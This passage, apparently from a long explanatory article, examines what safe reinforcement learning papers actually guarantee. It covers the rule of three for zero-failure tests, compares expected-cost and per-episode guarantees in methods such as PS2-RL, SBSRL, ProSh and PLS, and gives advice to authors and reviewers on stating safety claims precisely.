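This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, a test with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate and call it the rule of three.

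Medical researchers have long used the rule for side effects that do not appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in its trial. The table applies the same reasoning to test episodes.

| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean test if 1% of episodes fail |
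|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Practically zero |

Even a test with no cost in any episode may not establish that the mean cost is within budget. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, then 100 cost-free episodes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mean of 29.5, because 2.95% of episodes could cost 1,000 each. It takes 119 cost-free episodes to bring this upper limit below a budget of 25, and about 1,200 to do the same for CVaR at 10%. OQ-SAC's CVaR of 0 on *HalfCheetah* comes from 100 episodes per policy, so for any one of these policies, the test alone cannot exclude a true CVaR of almost 300, although a value that high is unlikely.

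In their work on step-wise constraints, Zuo and colleagues prove that even if every sample has exactly the same safe cost, the samples may come from a distribution whose mean is over the limit. Any valid test must therefore add a margin for rare costs missing from the samples.

The rule of three also depends on how the designer runs the test:

- The policy must stay fixed. During training it keeps changing, so 1,000 clean training episodes do not give a bound of 0.3% for the final policy.
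- The test conditions must match those in use. A test in dry weather does not limit the failure rate in rain.
- The designer must not choose the policy because it passed. Suppose 20 policies each fail in 3% of episodes. The chance that at least one of them gets through 100 episodes without a failure is about 62%, and a designer who picks that one and quotes the rule will be too optimistic.
- The bound covers one kind of failure. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple correction for M kinds, which replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n. For ten kinds of accident and 1,000 clean episodes, the upper bound for each kind that has not occurred rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

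The same calculation applies to seeds. If three training runs all produce safe policies, up to 63% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one, at the same level of confidence. With ten safe runs, the limit is 26%. Testing each policy for more episodes does not lower these limits, because it provides no information about policies the designer has not trained.

Very rare failures take many episodes to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in a million fails, a designer needs about three million episodes without a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests are so inefficient at finding rare catastrophes that they can create a false sense of safety. It recommends adversarial testing, in which researchers look for situations that make the agent fail. This can expose a rare failure much sooner, but the failure rate in such a search does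 not estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

### Tests combined with a guarantee for every episode

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report their tests in unusual detail and prove a guarantee that does not average over episodes. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy that quickly brings the system to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. A safety layer then checks every action of the main policy by simulating what would happen if the backup policy took over, and changes the action only as much as needed to keep a safe return possible.

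The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe at every step of every episode if it starts somewhere from which the backup policy can reach the small region safely and in time. This holds for any main policy, including an untrained one. The theorem assumes that the designer knows the exact equations of motion and that they contain no randomness.

In one of the two experiments, a simulated vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side of the centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. Yun and colleagues trained every method with ten seeds and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. The table includes Model Predictive Shielding (MPS), an earlier method that switches to a recovery policy when it classifies an action as unsafe. The last two columns describe how far the vehicle went beyond the limit.

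| Method | Safe episodes, all seeds | Safe episodes, worst seed | Largest excess per episode, averaged | Largest excess in any episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| MPS | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.004 m | 0.67 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 7.01 m | 76.94 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 0.40 m | 1.03 m |

The averaged excess for MPS was 4 millimetres, but in one episode the vehicle was 67 centimetres over the limit. An evaluation that reported only the average would have made MPS look almost perfect. CPO was safe in 64.2% of all episodes, but at least one of its ten policies was never safe.

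In the other experiment, a drone flies a vertical loop under a ceiling. CPO's worst policy again had no safe episodes. Across all seeds, 70% of CPO's episodes were safe, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the seeds, was 83%. Researchers use this mean to keep unusual runs from distorting a comparison, but those runs are often the ones that matter for safety.

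The measurements alone do not distinguish PS2-RL from a method without a guarantee. Yun and colleagues also tested an ordinary algorithm with a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. It was also safe in all 10,000 episodes of the vehicle task. On the drone task, it was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and its worst policy failed in 2 of 1,000. A 100-episode test of that policy would have shown no failures about 82% of the time.

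The guarantee applies to the main policy and the safety layer together. When Yun and colleagues switched off the layer for one trained drone policy, the drone broke through the ceiling in every one of 1,000 episodes, by about half a metre on average. With the layer on, the same policy was always safe.

For a single PS2-RL policy, 1,000 episodes without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, while the theorem implies a rate of zero if its assumptions hold. But the experiments do not test the most important assumption, that the safety layer's equations match the real system, because the simulated vehicle and drone obey those same equations. A real drone also meets gusts of wind, which the equations leave out.

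## How can a reader find out which promise a result makes?

Most of the papers discussed so far state their promise exactly, usually in a definition or a theorem. This statement may be many pages from the abstract, and much of it may be in symbols. Readers can use the procedure below to work out the promise without following a proof.

### Eight steps

1. Find the formal definition of safety before reading the claims. It is usually in a section called "Problem setting" or "Preliminaries", in a formula with the budget on one side.
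2. Underline every expectation and probability, and write next to each one what it is over: starting states, prompts, the policy's random choices, noise in the environment, training data or seeds. Look up the symbols too, because J_C and V(s) are expectations even though neither contains an E.
3. Look for positive parts, written (x)₊ or max(x, 0). If the paper sums over policies before taking the positive part, safe policies offset unsafe ones. If it takes an expectation first, safe episodes offset unsafe ones.
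4. Find which policy the theorem covers. It may be every policy in training, their average, the last one, or an ideal policy that the program only approximates.
5. List the assumptions. Common ones are a known safe policy, a known model of the environment, deterministic dynamics, and an exact critic (the part of the program that estimates future cost).
6. Compare the algorithm in the theorem with the one in the experiments. Phrases such as "in practice" and "practical implementation" often mark the point where they diverge.
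7. Check whether the experiments report individual episodes, individual seeds and worst values, or only averages.
8. Rewrite the claim as one sentence with all its qualifiers.

The finished sentence should have roughly this form:

If [assumptions], then with probability at least [number] over [source of randomness], [which policies] have [an expected cost or a cost in every episode] of at most [limit].

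A reader can test a stated guarantee against the 90/10 policy, which costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. If this policy could satisfy the guarantee with a budget of 25, the guarantee does not cap the cost of each episode.

### Checking assumptions and experiments

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises readers to check a theorem's assumptions before relying on it. The survey covers guarantees on reward, but the advice applies equally to cost. For example, some theorems assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. A designer can test this by collecting data with a random policy, fitting a linear prediction of future reward, and measuring its errors on held-out data. If the errors grow with episode length, the assumption is probably wrong.

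Steier also recommends "policy certificates", which bound how far the current policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's. Each episode gets a new bound, but because the bound is on expected reward, it does not limit how badly that episode can go.

Experiments often use their own definition of "safe". *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, calls a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If the maximum cost per episode is 1,000, a policy that reaches it in three episodes and has zero cost in the other 125 averages 23.4, so it counts as safe.

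Some papers report more, but not always in the main text. Hou and colleagues report the average cost of the worst 5% of test episodes in their main table, but they put the share of episodes within budget and the gap between the budget and that average in supplementary tables.

The quantity an algorithm controls in training can also differ from the quantity reported in its results. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a method called SL-SAC adjusts its penalty according to the highest-cost episodes, but its published tables give only mean costs. Readers can't tell from those tables whether the method achieved its aim.

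### Vignola and colleagues: safety throughout learning

Vignola and colleagues write in their abstract that their algorithm, SBSRL, "maintains safety throughout the learning process". The theorem supporting this claim limits the expected cost of each policy separately, so a low expected cost for one policy cannot offset a high one for another. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

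SBSRL draws M possible models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a tightened budget under all of them. The guarantee can fail if the true dynamics lie outside the Gaussian process's error bars, or if none of the M models is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics for every state and action. Each of these events has a probability of at most δ.

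The budget has to be tightened to allow for this distance:

margin = ζ × √n × T² × c_max / σ

n is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps, c_max is the highest possible cost per step, and σ is the size of the noise. With n = 3, T = 100, c_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, lowering the budget from 25 to 24 requires a ζ of about 0.000006.

To find a model that close, SBSRL may need a huge number of samples, roughly

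M = ln(1/δ) × exp( n × (B²/2 + φ) )

B bounds the error of the designer's prior model, and φ grows as ζ shrinks. Even with a modest φ of 2, B = 2, n = 3 and δ = 0.05, M is about 490,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that M can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Their Gaussian process simulations are therefore closer to the theory than their neural network version, but the theorem probably still doesn't cover them.

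In these simulations, SBSRL met the constraint at every iteration on two tasks with five seeds, while a version that used only the average model violated it on both. This is good evidence that the sampled models help. But each policy's estimated cost was an average over test episodes, so the result does not show that every episode was within budget.

In the race car experiment, the cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions with the obstacle. The paper states that SBSRL "maintains safety at all times" there, and plots the mean cost over three seeds. With a cost like this, any budget above zero permits some collisions.

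Vignola and colleagues are clear about what they prove. Besides the appendix that rules out a guarantee for each trajectory, the main text refers to "expected-cost safety", and the conclusion leaves limits on individual states to future work. The complete promise is:

With probability at least 1 − 2δ over the training data and sampled models, every policy in training and the returned policy have an expected cost of at most d. This guarantee holds if the noise is Gaussian, the prior model's error is within a known limit, and some policy is safe by a margin under every model within that limit.

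### ProSh: strict safety

*ProSh* has an unusually precise abstract, which states that the shield keeps actions "safe in expectation" and that the bound on expected cost depends on the accuracy of a critic. But the results section describes "absolute safety" on several tasks, and the conclusion says the method "enforces strict safety during training". Someone who read only the conclusion would expect a much stronger guarantee than the theorem provides.

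ProSh gives the agent a risk budget, which is the expected discounted cost it may still incur. The policy proposes several actions with probabilities and assigns part of the budget to each. A critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. If the average of the assigned amounts exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the safest action with just enough probability to bring the average within budget.

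For example, suppose the budget is 10, the proposed action has an expected cost of 40, and the safest action has a cost of 0. Ignoring discounting, the shield lets the agent take the proposed action with probability 1/4. As with the coin toss in S-OPS, the agent can still take the dangerous action as long as the average cost is within budget.

The safety theorem is

expected discounted cost ≤ starting budget + 2e / (1 − γ)

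where e is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the slack is 400e. With a starting budget of 10, an error of 0.025 doubles the bound to 20. If each step costs at most 1, no episode can have a discounted cost above 200, and an error of 0.475 is enough to raise the bound to that level. Because e is a maximum over all states, one badly misjudged state can make the bound useless, even if the agent rarely goes there.

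The conclusion also says that the theoretical results focus on deterministic environments. This restriction applies to the theorem on reward, which shows that good policies remain available under the shield. The safety theorem covers random environments too.

Several differences separate the theory from the program:

- A further theorem covers an agent that replaces a small share of its actions with random ones. If that share is 1%, the bound rises by about 134. The program instead adds Gaussian noise to every action while exploring.
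- In the theory, the amount assigned to an action must be at least the critic's estimate of its cost. The formula for the implementation has a minimum where the theory has a maximum, which is probably a misprint, but a reader would have to check the code.

The paper reports means and standard deviations over three seeds. ProSh's average cost stayed within budget throughout training on the two running tasks. On the two circle tasks, the paper claims "absolute safety" only after a few steps. On *PointGoal*, it describes every algorithm except PPO-Sauté as unsafe, although ProSh's average cost was below the limit. "Absolute safety" in this paper therefore describes average costs, not the safety of every episode.

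The complete promise is:

If the critic's error is at most e for every state and action, and the starting budget is at least the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost (with a small adjustment for discounting), every shielded policy's expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus 2e/(1 − γ).

### Provably Lifetime Safe RL: from learning to operation

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). The abstract describes "ensuring the safety of a policy throughout the lifetime from learning to operation". It mentions high probability, but not that the constraint limits an expected cost.

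PLS has two stages:

1. It trains a policy on a fixed dataset of past episodes. The policy takes two targets as inputs, one for reward and one for cost. The actual averages often differ from these targets.
2. It deploys the policy with cautious targets, measures the actual reward and cost, and uses Gaussian processes to predict the results of other targets. It tries new targets only if a pessimistic prediction of their average cost is within the budget.

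The pessimistic prediction adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted cost. With 100 possible pairs of targets and a δ of 0.05, the multiple is about 5.04 at the tenth deployment. If the predicted average is 15 and the standard deviation is 1, the pessimistic prediction is 20.04. This exceeds a budget of 20, so PLS would not rely on this prediction to call the targets safe.

The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy PLS deploys has an expected cost within the budget. It assumes that at least one pair of targets is safe from the start, that the Gaussian process is a suitable model, that similar targets lead to similar costs, and that measurement errors are Gaussian. A separate theorem justifies using the Gaussian process, but that theorem requires nearly deterministic transitions and is exact only in the limit of a large dataset.

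The assumption about measurement errors can fail when accidents are rare. Suppose a policy has a cost of 300 in 10% of episodes and zero in the rest, so its average cost is 30. If each measurement averages five episodes, about 59% of measurements will show a cost of zero, even though the policy's average cost is well over a budget of 20.

A reader can also check what "lifetime" covers. PLS incurs no cost in the first stage because the agent only studies existing data, but collecting that data may have incurred a lot of cost. For the second stage, the theorem assumes that the environment stays the same, so it does not cover a robot whose brakes wear out after a year of use.

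In the experiments, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost over five runs was within the budget of 20 on all nine tasks. On *Ant-Velocity*, the mean was 16.4 and the standard deviation 3.8, so a run one standard deviation above the mean would be over budget. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that "a small number of unsafe deployments may occur" because the guarantee is probabilistic and accurate models are not always feasible.

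The table sets the wording of each abstract beside a shortened version of the promise.

| Algorithm | Wording in the abstract | What the theorem promises |
|---|---|---|
| SBSRL | "maintains safety throughout the learning process" | With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy in training has an expected cost within budget, if the prior model is good enough and a safe policy is available |
| ProSh | "guarantees safety even at training time" | Every shielded policy has an expected discounted cost within the starting budget plus 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the critic's largest error |
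| PLS | "ensuring the safety of a policy throughout the lifetime from learning to operation" | With probability at least 1 − δ, every deployed policy has an expected cost within budget, if the Gaussian process fits and the first targets are safe |

The 90/10 policy could satisfy all three promises with a budget of 25.

### The main results in one table

The next table applies the same test to the main results from earlier sections, assuming a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step. It leaves out standard Lagrangian methods with neural networks, which have no such guarantee.

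| Result | Promise | Main conditions | Could the 90/10 policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in training has an expected cost within budget | Known safe policy, finitely many states | Yes |
| PMD-PD-Zero | The expected cost, averaged over all iterates, is within budget | Exact cost of each policy, known slack, enough iterations | Yes |
| CPO, Proposition 2 | After each update, the expected discounted cost is within budget plus a slack | No estimation errors | Yes |
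| SCPO | After each update, the expected cost of an episode's worst step is within a limit | No estimation errors | Only if the limit is at least 0.1 |
| Regularised primal-dual method (2024) | With probability at least 1 − δ, strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes | Finitely many states, some strictly safe policy | Yes |
| Online RPGPD | With probability at least 1 − δ, the last policy's expected cost is within budget plus ε | Suitable features and policy class, known slack | Yes |
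| HC-RLHF | The probability of returning a model with an expected cost over the limit is at most δ | Large test set, unchanged mix of prompts | Yes |
| Sauté RL | The total cost of an episode is within budget with probability one | Infinite penalty, a policy with a finite average penalty | No |
| InferenceGuard | The safety cost of a response is within budget with probability one | Infinite penalty, exactly optimal policy | No |
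| Classical shield | The agent never has an accident | Correct model, start from which safety is possible | No |
| δ-shield | Each action's risk is within a multiple of the lowest available risk | Correct model | Possibly |
| Saturated shield | The probability of an accident is within a limit | Fully known model | Only if the limit is at least 0.1 |
| PS2-RL | The system is safe at every step of every episode | Exact equations without randomness, suitable start | No |

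The promises in the first seven rows limit an expected cost or a sum of expected costs, except SCPO's, which limits the expected cost of the worst step. The strongest promises in the table hold only with either an ideal optimiser or an accurate model.

### When an average is the right thing to limit

An expected-cost promise often suits energy use, routine wear or money. Suppose a company runs delivery robots, and C is the energy that one trip uses. With the 90/10 policy, 10,000 independent trips use 100,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of only 3,000. The company pays one electricity bill for the whole fleet, so trips that use little energy offset those that use a lot.

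This reasoning works only if harm grows in proportion to cost, so that a trip that uses twice the energy is twice as bad. Gradual wear on a gearbox may meet this condition. But if one overload can break a gear, the designer needs a limit on each step instead.

An expected-cost guarantee is also not enough if a single episode can cost more than the system can tolerate. If each robot's battery holds 50 units, the 90/10 policy strands a robot on one trip in ten. The company would then need a limit on every trip, even though the cost is energy.

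The trips must also be fairly independent. If cold weather raises energy use across the whole fleet on the same day, a large fleet does not smooth out the daily total. The same party should also bear all the costs. A hospital can average its electricity use over patients, but one patient's safe operation does not compensate another patient for an injury.

Where these conditions hold, a limit on every episode can reduce reward unnecessarily. *ProSh* gives an example with a budget of 0.5. The best policy under an expected-cost limit chooses between two actions with equal probability, so its average reward and average cost are both 0.5. A classical shield would block one of the actions, and a method like Sauté RL would also rule out this policy because one of its possible episodes has a cost above 0.5. Losing that reward is unnecessary if the cost is energy, but may be justified if the cost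 is a collision.

### What authors and reviewers can do

The simplest improvement is to put the word "expected" in the abstract. Vignola and colleagues could write that SBSRL "keeps the expected cost of every policy within budget during learning, with high probability". This is about as short as the current wording and much harder to misread. Authors can also state which policies the theorem covers and reserve "absolute" or "strict" for limits on individual episodes.

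The evaluation by Tetteh and Fleming is a useful model for experiments. It reports mean reward alongside mean cost and CVaR at 10%, because an agent can become safe by no longer attempting its task. Authors who follow it should also report the share of episodes within budget and the results of the worst seed. Publishing the cost of every test episode would let readers compute any other measure of cost.

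Conference rules already support much of this. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers that do not include its checklist. The first question on the checklist is whether the claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidelines, these claims should match the theoretical and experimental results and include important assumptions. Authors may mention an ambitious goal as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not attain it.

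The checklist also includes items on stating the full assumptions of each theorem and discussing limitations, such as a small number of runs. Its question about claims does not mention averages, so authors could answer "yes" without noticing that "safe" in the abstract means "safe on average". The same template describes appendices as optional reading for reviewers, so a reviewer may never see a clear definition placed there, like the one by Vignola and colleagues.

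Reviewers can ask authors to state their main safety claim in one sentence, then compare that sentence with the abstract. This fits the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), under which reviewers assess whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. For theory papers, reviewers also assess whether the proofs are correct, the assumptions appropriate and the scope clear. A proof can be correct while the abstract suggests a stronger result, so reviewers need to check both.

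Authors may fear that a more modest claim will count against them. NeurIPS (2026) advises reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that authors should generally be rewarded for being open about limitations. Reviewers of safety papers could likewise credit authors who write "expected cost" in the abstract, even when a competing paper with the same kind of theorem simply uses the word "safe".
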